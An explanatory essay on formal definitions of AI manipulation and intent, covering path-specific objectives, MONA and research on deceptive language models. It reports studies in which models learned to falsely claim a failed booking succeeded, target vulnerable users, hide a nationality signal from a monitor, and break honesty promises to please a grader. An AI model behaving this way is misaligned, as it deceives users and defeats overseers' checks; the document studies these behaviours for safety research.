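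Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They also give the example of making users type out a command in full before they delete a project, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop a malicious person. The method suits states like these, which are safe from accidents but not from deliberate attack.

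Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs might be relatively stable in this sense, since most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. *The AI's Poker Face* gives some reason for doubt, because it describes a chatbot that moved people's opinions without instructions to take a side. However, stability requires only that accidental changes are unlikely to be bad, and the experiment did not show whether these changes were bad.

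### The path-specific objective

Under ordinary training, a system chooses the action *a* with the highest expected score, E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))], where *Z* is the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues replace this with

E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*₀))]

where *a*₀ is a default action. They call this a path-specific objective, because it counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. (Strictly, the objective is the gain over the default action's score, but subtracting that fixed amount does not change which action is best.)

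The designer picks a default action and a policy that the system is assumed to follow at later steps. A simulation predicts how the delicate state would develop if the system took the default action now. The simulation then runs again for each action the system might actually take. In these runs, the robust part of the world responds to the action, but the delicate state follows the course predicted for the default action. The system is trained to take the action that scores best in these runs.

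The delicate state still affects everything else, and the system can still observe it. A recommender may therefore detect that a user has become interested in politics and recommend accordingly. But it cannot improve its score by causing the interest, because the score is calculated in a world where the user's opinions take the same course whatever the recommender shows. The diagram for this world has no path from the action to the delicate state, so by Everitt and colleagues' test there is no instrumental control incentive. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the system doesn't intend to affect the delicate state, on one formal account of intention.

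With cookery as the default in the earlier example, the path-specific objective scores politics at 0.4 and cookery at 0.5, the same as with the frozen model. If the default is instead a random feed whose political posts harden the user slightly, raising clicks on politics to 55 per cent, politics scores 0.55 and cookery still scores 0.5. Neither default gives the system an incentive to change the user, but the system recommends cookery under the first and politics under the second.

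So this method also needs a baseline. Somebody has to decide how the user's opinions would have developed by default, though not whether the final opinions are good or bad. Farquhar and colleagues call this default development the state's "natural" distribution and suggest three ways to estimate it.

| Method | What stands in for the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Its course under a trusted alternative policy | Designers can simulate the whole system well |
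| State baseline | Its course under a rule for how it usually changes | Designers know how the state tends to develop |
| Fixed state | A recorded value, such as the starting one | The state should change relatively little |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled method and the other two as rules of thumb. The frozen preference model is an example of a fixed state. Whichever method a designer uses, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the system is choosing. If it did, the system could improve its score by changing the estimate. Using the system's actual policy and actual effects as the "baseline" is equivalent to ordinary training.

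### Why experiments cannot supply the number

Except for effects over a single time step, a company generally can't measure the natural course of users' opinions by running an experiment that gives some users the candidate feed and others the default. More data alone would not fix this.

Suppose a post makes someone visit the site more often. The path-specific objective should count the clicks from the extra visits. But those visits also change the person's opinions, and the objective should use the opinions they would have developed by default. The calculation therefore requires a person who visits as often as someone who saw the candidate post, but whose opinions developed as if they had visited at the default rate. No one in either group of the experiment fits this description, and no one in a larger experiment would either. In technical terms, the effect is not identifiable, because one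 variable, the number of visits, would need to take two values at once.

In a simulation, the researcher knows all the rules and can set the two values separately. Outside a simulation, designers need assumptions about how the two versions of events relate, and no experiment can check all of them. Farquhar and colleagues say weaker assumptions could sometimes at least put limits on the answer.

The estimate can be inaccurate and still remove the incentive. As long as it doesn't depend on the system's action, there is no causal path from that action through the user's opinions to the system's reward, so the system has no incentive to influence those opinions. If a company wrongly estimated how its users' opinions would naturally develop, its recommender might serve them badly, but it would still gain nothing from changing their opinions to match the estimate.

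### Barging someone into a river

In the first of Farquhar and colleagues' two experiments, a small puzzle, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long route or a short one that a person is blocking. It can also open the short route by pushing the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
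| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. A designer could prevent this with a penalty of 11 for barging, which would reduce the total to −1 and make the long way the best choice. But the designer would need to know in advance that barging is bad and roughly how bad, and designers lack that knowledge for a state like someone's opinions.

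The researchers instead gave the agent a path-specific objective with a fixed state. When the agent evaluates its options, it treats the person as staying where they are. If the person is on the path, barging appears to achieve nothing, since the short way would still be blocked. The agent therefore takes the long way and scores 1. This is also the best possible score under the penalty, which the agent was not given.

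They then gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of taking a random action at each step, so that it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident. After an accident, the fixed state is "in the river", and the agent takes the short way and collects its reward of 10. Its average reward rose to 1.43. With the hidden penalty subtracted, the average was 0.9, slightly worse than the careful agent's 1 because of the accidents. An agent that refused the short way even after an accident would have done worse still.

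Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. It is easier to accept for ice cream than for a person's opinions. Under the same rule, a recommender that accidentally made someone more hostile to immigrants would treat the hostility as the user's current taste and recommend more articles to suit it. The recommender could avoid this by always using the opinions the user held on joining, but it would then also ignore changes of mind it had not caused.

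### The news simulation again

The second experiment uses Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article a user will click on. Users who get articles they like become more loyal and visit more often. By assumption, they also become more interested in whatever they see. The outer layer of training, which runs every 10 steps, again creates the incentive to change users.

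Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change what people want. They left the networks' ordinary learning alone and changed only the score that the outer layer uses to pick winners. With a fixed state, a recommender's score depended on what users would have clicked on with their starting preferences. With the policy baseline, the score used the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, the same stand-in that Carroll and colleagues use. The state baseline assumed that users come to like their favourite type of article slightly more at every step.

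Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 runs with different random seeds. All three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

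They also tested context swapping, a remedy from Krueger and colleagues that moves each recommender to a different set of users at every step so that it doesn't benefit from the users it has just changed. This slowed drift at first, but only because it slowed learning. Swapping eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and drift then increased. Each recommender also returns to the same users after a fixed number of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

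The path-specific recommenders did not stop the drift. Even a policy that recommended articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which makes their interests drift faster, whether or not it benefits from the drift. Preferences in the simulation are therefore unstable as defined by Farquhar and colleagues, who conclude that removing the incentive does not guarantee safety.

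The experiment's measure of success is also crude. Drift is the distance between users' starting preferences and their current ones, so every change counts as equally suspect. The causal approach was supposed to make that standard unnecessary. In the barging puzzle, the researchers could check the agent against a hidden penalty. They had no such check for the recommender because, as they admit, designers don't really know what good behaviour towards people's preferences would be. The experiment supports the claim that the incentive caused some of the drift, but it can't show whether users were better off without it.

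### What the designer still has to decide

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires someone to draw the diagram, and it is often unclear how to divide the real world into separate variables. Someone must also observe the delicate state, at least partly, which is hard when the state is a belief. A single example of harmless-looking behaviour that does damage can disprove stability, but they see no general way to prove stability and expect it to be a matter of evidence and degree.

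They also say that deciding what counts as delicate is ethically complicated, and their own experiment shows how much can depend on it. With loyalty classed as robust, a recommender is free to make people visit as often as possible. Someone who worries about compulsive use would class the habit of visiting as delicate, and the results would then look much worse, since none of the three versions slowed the growth of loyalty. Designers who use the method don't have to rank a person's possible opinions, but they still have to choose which parts of the person a system may use.

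### Language models and assistants

Companies often train language models on human ratings of their answers, and the diagram for this looks much like the recommender's. Ward and colleagues point out that people must read an answer before they rate it, so the answer can affect their state of mind, which in turn affects the rating. This path gives the model an instrumental control incentive over the rater's preferences, even when the exchange is a single answer. Giving the rater an AI adviser that points out errors doesn't remove the path, and it gives the model an added incentive to deceive the adviser.

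Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models do learn to act on this kind of incentive. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them without being told which users they were, while behaving properly with everyone else.

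Some recent assistants have a longer version of the same path. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, describe how the company Slingshot AI trained a dialogue agent using predictions of what users would do over several time horizons. In live tests, the agent kept users for significantly longer and also did better on positive behaviours and markers of therapeutic progress. A diagram of this system would have a path from the agent's replies, through the user's state of mind, to the training signal, and it would look the same whether users stayed because the conversations helped them or because they had become dependent on them. Cutting the path would remove the incentive to make users dependent, but also the incentive to help them, which a therapist ought to have.

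Many developers train against a fixed preference model, which learns from human ratings before it scores the assistant's answers. This cuts the path through the user, much as Everitt and colleagues' frozen model does. But a frozen model keeps any faults in the ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested which answers a preference model favoured among several generated at a time by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model. The preference model sometimes favoured answers that could leave users less in charge of their own judgment, such as a direct ruling on a personal value question, over answers that left the choice to the user. The preference was not strong. Still, an assistant could learn from such a model to undermine people's judgment, even though its score doesn't depend on any actual change in them.

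The most direct application of Everitt and colleagues' theorem to language models is MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so the system has an instrumental control incentive over all later states and rewards. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive over everything after the current step. They describe the frozen-model recommender as a special case of MONA with no reward from the real environment.

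In one of their tests, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a second model penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without using it.

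The hidden code came back when the researchers stopped asking an overseer whether a rewrite looked useful and instead had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, using the result as the approval. The approval now depended on the real consequences of the rewrite, so the model learned to signal to the frozen copy. Path-specific objectives fail in the same way if the estimate of the delicate state depends on the system's action.

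Applied to an assistant, MONA should remove any incentive to upset or flatter someone today to get a better rating next week. It does not prevent flattery that earns a better rating immediately, and the researchers say it cannot. The assistant also still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. None of the researchers' three tests involved changing a user's beliefs or preferences, and no published study appears to have trained a language model with a path-specific objective that treats those as delicate.

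*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language model draw a causal influence diagram of its task, refer to it before acting, and revise it as new information arrives. This may help the model predict harm, but it does not change the incentives from training.

A trained system may also behave in ways that its training did not reward. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams to study whether training can make a system report its beliefs honestly. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which its developers cannot check. One system might learn to report what it believes, and another to give whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both get full marks. Friedl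 and colleagues prove that training based only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system. Their theorem concerns honesty, but the same difficulty applies to manipulation. A diagram of the training shows whether changing people would have raised the system's score. Even if it would not have, the system could still have learned a goal that later gives it a reason to change them.

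## Defining manipulation by the system's intent

Krueger and colleagues found that a system can have an incentive to change people and never act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives several possible reasons, including too little data, too little training, and a learning process that converges on a mediocre strategy. Definitions based on intent are meant to exclude these unused incentives and any changes that a system causes by accident.

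Many researchers avoid the word "intent" and instead write that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that this phrase is unclear. Building on earlier work, they propose a counterfactual test. Suppose the effect on the person were certain to happen whatever the system did. If some other action would then serve the system just as well, it chose its original action for that effect.

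### A test with two videos

Suppose a recommender can show a user either an outrage clip or a documentary. The clip earns 3 points now and the documentary earns 5, but the clip also makes the user more extreme, which earns another 4 points later. The test compares the system's choice in this situation with the choice it would make if the user would become more extreme whichever item it showed.

| Situation | Outrage clip | Documentary | Choice |
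|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clip makes the user extreme | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 | Clip |
| The user becomes extreme anyway | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Documentary |

The system switches to the documentary when the user would be extreme whichever video it showed. It therefore showed the clip in order to make the user extreme, so it intended the change.

Now suppose the clip earns 6 points now instead of 3.

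| Situation | Outrage clip | Documentary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clip makes the user extreme | 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 | Clip |
| The user becomes extreme anyway | 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Clip |

The system shows the clip either way, so by this test the change in the user is a side effect. Yet the user ends up just as extreme as in the first case, and the system still gains 4 points from the change. Many people would find it odd to call the first case manipulation and the second an accident, and the fuller definitions do not all agree that the change in the second case is a side effect.

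### When there is more than one reason

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) develops a version of this test as part of a theory of moral responsibility. It describes the world with variables and equations, gives the agent probabilities for how the world might be, and assumes that the agent maximises its expected score. It then defines what it means to intend an action, to intend to affect a variable, and to intend a particular outcome.

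An agent intends an action if it performs the action, has at least one alternative, and expects no alternative to do better. This excludes an epileptic seizure, for example, because the person could not have done otherwise.

Under the simple test, applied earlier to the two videos, an agent intends to affect a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good once that variable is held at the value the chosen action would give it. This test gives the wrong result when an agent has two sufficient reasons to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Under this test, Louis therefore intended neither death.

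They solve this by holding several variables fixed at once, using the smallest set that removes the agent's reason to act. Louis has no reason to plant the bomb if both deaths are certain, but he still has a reason if only one of them is, so he intends both. If he cared only about killing Rufus, holding Rufus's death fixed would remove his reason to plant the bomb, and Sibella's death would be a side effect.

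This also changes the result for the 6-point clip. The recommender has two reasons to show it: the immediate clicks and the more extreme user. The documentary scores 6 if only the immediate clicks are held at 6, and 9 if only the user's extremity is held at the level the clip produces, both below the clip's 10. If both are held fixed, the documentary also scores 10, so the recommender did intend to make the user more extreme.

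But this result depends on which variables the model separates. If the model has no separate variable for immediate clicks and attaches the 6 points directly to the choice of the clip, the user's extremity is the only variable to hold fixed, and it becomes a side effect again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intent depends on the model. They discuss a person who diverts a trolley into a man on a side track, knowing that the collision will stop it before it kills five others. The person intends the collision but not the man's death if the two are separate variables, but does intend the death if they are one variable.

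An agent intends a particular outcome only if it intends to affect the variable and the outcome is the best one it considers possible. For example, a surgeon who performs a risky cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death if the patient dies.

The result also depends on which alternatives the test includes. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with unemployment, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with another job at the same pay, he intended only to impress her. Similarly, if engineers compared an outrage clip only with other clips that would make the user equally extreme, holding the user's extremity fixed would change nothing, and they would find no intent to cause it. Adding a documentary to the alternatives could reverse the finding. A definition based on intent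 therefore still needs a kind of baseline, because someone must decide what else the system might have done.

### What criminal law adds

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law instead, partly so that a developer's idea of intent has some chance of matching a court's. For Ashton, an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
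- It can observe or infer the result.
- It foresees, by its own estimate, that its action can cause the result.
- It aims at the result.

An agent can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who takes a very long shot and happens to hit still intended to kill. An agent also intends the steps that are necessary to reach its goal. A court once found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, a recommender that needs to make users extreme to get more clicks directly intends to make them extreme, even though its reward depends only on clicks.

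Aims can be hard to establish, so Ashton also accepts an implicit aim. An agent has one if it could foresee that some other available action was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by saying that courts already do the same when they cannot observe what the accused was thinking. Read literally, though, this definition covers nearly every foreseen side effect. The documentary was less likely to make the user extreme, so showing the 6-point clip would always count as direct intent.

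*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes an addition to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to cover foreseen side effects, which it treats separately as "oblique" intent. It uses the standard example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance money. The bomber does not want the passengers to die, but knows that they will if the bomb explodes. Under the counterfactual test, the bomber does not intend to kill them, because the bomber would plant the bomb even if they were going to die anyway. Under English law, however, oblique intent can be enough for murder.

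An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it directly intends something else and is almost certain that the side effect will follow, either from the action or from the action's success. The second possibility matters when the action is likely to fail. Suppose a bomber has an aim other than killing the passengers, and his bomb has a 10 per cent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they will almost certainly die if he gets what he wants, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

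Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm in this way more often than by aiming at it, because they pursue a single goal and lack common sense. If oblique intent is enough for manipulation, the main question is whether the system predicted, with near certainty, that the clip would make the user extreme, and it no longer matters much whether the clip earns 3 points or 6.

Ashton also defines "ulterior" intent, a commitment to do something later if certain circumstances arise. A recommender with a fixed policy of provoking partisan users would have this intent even before it had any such users. The definition is therefore useful for checking a system before release, when it has not yet harmed any users.

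### Outcomes the system did not cause

Ward and colleagues adopt several of Ashton's requirements but define only direct intent. They also correct a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. They illustrate the flaw with a recommender that scores a point whenever the user watches. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and will watch anything that matches this preference or is addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender a high score, but the recommender cannot cause this.

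Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended outcome to be the best possible one. Their definition therefore implies that the recommender intends the user to "watch" only while asleep. Ward and colleagues instead consider each set of circumstances separately, and exclude those in which the user would have watched whatever the system did. If π is the system's policy and π′ is an alternative, the system intends a set of outcomes *Y* in circumstances *W* when

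E[score under π] ≤ E[score under π′, with *Y* held in *W* as it would be under π]

and no smaller *Y* or *W* would be enough. The left side is what the system actually expects. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes *Y* anyway. In the first video example, these are 7 and 9. The requirement to use the smallest sets keeps out unwanted extras. Someone may donate to a charity to help people, impress friends and get a tax deduction, but does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter.

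Ward and colleagues prove that intent requires the same path through a causal influence diagram as an instrumental control incentive. Unlike an incentive, which depends on what the best possible policy would gain, intent depends on why the system chose the policy it has.

Their recommender also shows a limit of defining manipulation by intent. It can get the highest score either by matching the user's preference or by always showing addictive content, and Ward and colleagues call the second policy "manipulative". But under both policies the system intends to make the user watch, because if the user were certain to watch, any other policy would score just as well. The test can therefore identify what the system is trying to achieve, but it can't distinguish a helpful way of achieving it from a manipulative one.

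### Building deception out of intent

Deception is easier to separate from honest influence because it involves a false belief. Ward, Toni and colleagues defined it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), using a similar account of intent. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) sets out the conditions: one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the claim, and the first agent does not believe the claim.

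The example is a war game. A defender is either strong or weak, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The attacker sees only this choice, and does best by attacking when the defender retreats. The defender therefore always defends. When it is weak, the attacker wrongly takes it to be strong and does not attack. The weak defender would retreat if the attacker were certain not to attack, so it defends to prevent an attack. This meets all the conditions for the weak defender to have deceived the attacker.

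The definition of deception excludes honest mistakes, because an agent that believes its own false claim is not deceiving anyone. It also excludes a lot of manipulation that involves no falsehood. For example, a clip that provokes outrage can make someone more extreme even if every detail in it is accurate.

### Trying the test on language models

The definitions assume that someone knows what the system expects and values, but nobody has a list of either for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural version, which requires only that an observer fix an outcome in the system's environment and see whether the system's behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always responds optimally and changes its behaviour only for a strictly higher score, conditions that real models only approximate.

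They tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change means GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

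In another trial, GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But adding a sentence to a prompt can change more than the one outcome it is meant to hold fixed. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

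In 2024 experiments, Williams and Carroll repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user and got an error message that the user could not see. It learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

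The false report looks like deception as *Honesty Is the Best Policy* defines it, because the user believed something false and the model had received the error message. To test whether the model lied to get the thumbs-up, one could guarantee it a good rating and see whether it still lied. A model that had simply learned to report success after every error would still lie, so the test would find no intent to get the rating, even though training for good ratings had produced the habit.

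The finding that the models targeted the most susceptible users is somewhat better evidence of intent. The models relied on cues in users' backgrounds, such as signs that someone was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Behaviour that appears only where it is rewarded is hard to call accidental, though it could still be a learned response to the cues.

Williams and Carroll also gave the trained models a private scratchpad to reason in. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but the models mostly justified whatever behavior training had rewarded. This complicates the definition of deception, because a model whose reasoning has led it to accept a false claim may no longer be deceiving when it repeats the claim. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on common tests for flattery and toxic language.

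### Changing what a model believes

These experiments used a small model and simulated users. More recent work has looked for similar motives in much more capable models, which bring a new difficulty, because they may recognise a test and behave accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an example in which GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between its user's wishes and its grader's, treated this as a test, and sided with the user. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.)

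Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs instead of their prompts. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Any difference in the copies' behavior shows whose approval the model is pursuing.

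The documents must describe both parties. In early trials where they described only one, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model trying to please users could therefore look as though it was trying to please the grader. To check the final method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

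They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training, all without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
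| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The method varied that belief while keeping the task the same, so the result is stronger evidence of purpose than a single lie would be. It does not show that the released o3 behaved this way, because that model also had safety training.

The experiment also does not test for manipulation, because it varied what the model thought would earn approval, not whether the model thought a person would change anyway. Højmark and colleagues say their method could measure other dispositions. To look for intent to change people, researchers could teach one copy of a model that users will adopt some opinion anyway, and another copy that users will adopt it only if someone persuades them. If only the second copy argued for the opinion, that would be good evidence that the model intended to change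 users' minds.

### Reading the model's reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers possible evidence of intent. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn conversations about matters such as purchases, life plans and emotional problems. In each turn, the model wrote a private thought and a public reply. A language model judge read both, using the thoughts to identify hidden intentions, and scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

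Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it is about as capable. Yue and colleagues also changed the goals in the prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for fostering dependence rose by 0.7 points when it was told to pursue aims such as steering the user towards an option or increasing dependence, and fell by 1.41 when it was told to respect the user's autonomy. The same changes had almost no effect on how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4.

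The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that its tactics partly follow its goals, as one would expect if it intended the tactics' effects. But every scenario gave the model a goal in an instruction hidden from the user, so the scores do not show what it would try to do unprompted. GPT-4o served as both the user and the judge, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may not react as people do.

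A model's written reasoning may also not be the reason for its reply. Højmark and colleagues point out that models can act on beliefs about their graders without mentioning them, and that their written reasoning often doesn't match what they then do. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that explanations given afterwards are even less reliable. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had reached exactly the same internal state at that point, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When asked later, the models still named choices, which were spread across the ten options. Asking a chatbot why it gave some advice is therefore a poor way to find out whether it meant to manipulate anyone.

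Shkolnikov also warns against inferring intent from a single false statement. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, but never in order to mislead. Language models also pick their words partly at random. In one experiment, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false in cases where the random choice could produce a false answer. Some were false even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

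Another experiment approximates the test of intent. The two models played the role of a trading program that had used an inside tip and then had to report to its manager. In some versions the manager already knew about the tip, so a denial could not mislead her. When she didn't know, Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The prospect of misleading her therefore partly caused the preference.

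However, the size of the effect depended heavily on how the questions were worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. The models also did not seem to be denying the tip for profit. In an exploratory comparison, telling them to maximise returns made them more likely to conceal the tip even when concealing it would lose the money.

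Shkolnikov stresses that none of this shows where a deceptive goal came from, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. The goal's origin matters less for defining manipulation than for deciding whether a model has goals of its own, because a sales script can mislead a customer regardless of who wrote it.

### Thresholds and hidden models

One objection to defining manipulation by intent is that there is no agreed point at which a system has intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes intent as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective, and finds no consensus on how to tell whether a system is doing this. The behavioural test attributes intent too readily. It implies that a thermostat intends to warm a room, because the thermostat switches the heating off if someone lights a fire.

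Ward and colleagues reply that the more closely a system resembles a rational agent, the more sense it makes to attribute intent to it. Researchers can also report a degree of intent, as Højmark and colleagues in effect do with a gap between 87 and 9 per cent. This helps them compare models, but a regulator who wanted to ban intentional manipulation would still have to choose a threshold.

Another objection is that intent depends on a system's expectations, which are usually hidden. Ashton is fairly optimistic about this, because investigators can inspect a program's internal workings, which they cannot do with a person. But some systems learn which actions are rewarded without explicitly predicting their results. Ashton also raises the possibility that an algorithm could avoid "intending" a crime by underestimating the chance that its actions would cause one.

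Researchers have since made some progress in looking inside models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness of grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation. These findings concern graders, so to establish intent to manipulate, researchers would need to find a model's predictions about a user's mind and show that they affected its choice of words.

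### Manipulators who don't care how

A person can manipulate others without setting out to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites the philosopher Baron's argument that a manipulator need only intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. This describes many recommenders fairly well. A system that pursues clicks may have no representation of users' opinions, in which case it cannot intend to change them, but it may still do so. Under the strict definitions, this would not count as manipulation because the system represents so little about people.

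One reply is to widen the definition to include recklessness, which in law usually means consciously taking an unreasonable risk. A system unaware of the risk would not be reckless, though it might be negligent, or its developer might be reckless. Ashton points out that deciding which risks are unreasonable requires an outside standard and a ranking of harms by severity, and that small risks add up when a system acts many times. If each conversation has a one in a thousand chance of doing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm in a thousand conversations is 63 per cent. Much of the appeal of intent was that it seemed to avoid ranking outcomes, but a definition that includes recklessness requires such a ranking.

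### Whether designers can hide behind the system

If manipulation requires intent, a company might argue that it never intended to manipulate anyone and that its software cannot be guilty of anything. Ashton calls this a responsibility gap. The company would not be liable for helping its software commit a crime either, because helping is an offence only if there is a crime, and the law does not regard an algorithm as able to commit one.

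A 2020 case in Singapore shows how a court might deal with the problem. A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange left it without market data. The Court of Appeal reasoned that the program was deterministic, so the relevant intentions were those of the programmer, who had set the emergency price nine months earlier. This reasoning is hard to apply to a system that learned its own behaviour, because perhaps no one ever chose that behaviour.

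*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* maintains that designers remain responsible for making a system safe even when the system is said to have intent. Ashton argues that a good test for intent could make it harder for designers to escape blame. A company that could have tested its system for intent to cause harm would struggle to claim ignorance, since courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it. Lawmakers can also avoid relying on intent alone, as the European Union does with a rule on manipulative AI that covers a system's "objective" or its "effect".

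## Defining manipulation by how it affects a person's reasoning

The main rival to the formal approaches defines manipulation by how the influence works on a person's mind. Exploiting a weakness in someone's reasoning is manipulation, while giving them good reasons to change their mind is not, however much or little they change.

Suppose two chatbots each persuade a smoker to quit, one by accurately describing the risks and the other by inventing a story about a smoker of the same age who has just died. Because the outcomes are the same, comparing them with a baseline would not distinguish the chatbots, which may also have had the same incentive and intention. Most people would still say that only the second chatbot manipulated anyone, apparently because of the method it used.

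Experiments also suggest that the size of a change in belief reveals little about the method used to produce it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief, and was not consistently better at lowering it. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory, and came away trusting AI more, so their impressions would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers told the model to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that it had relied heavily on misleading claims.

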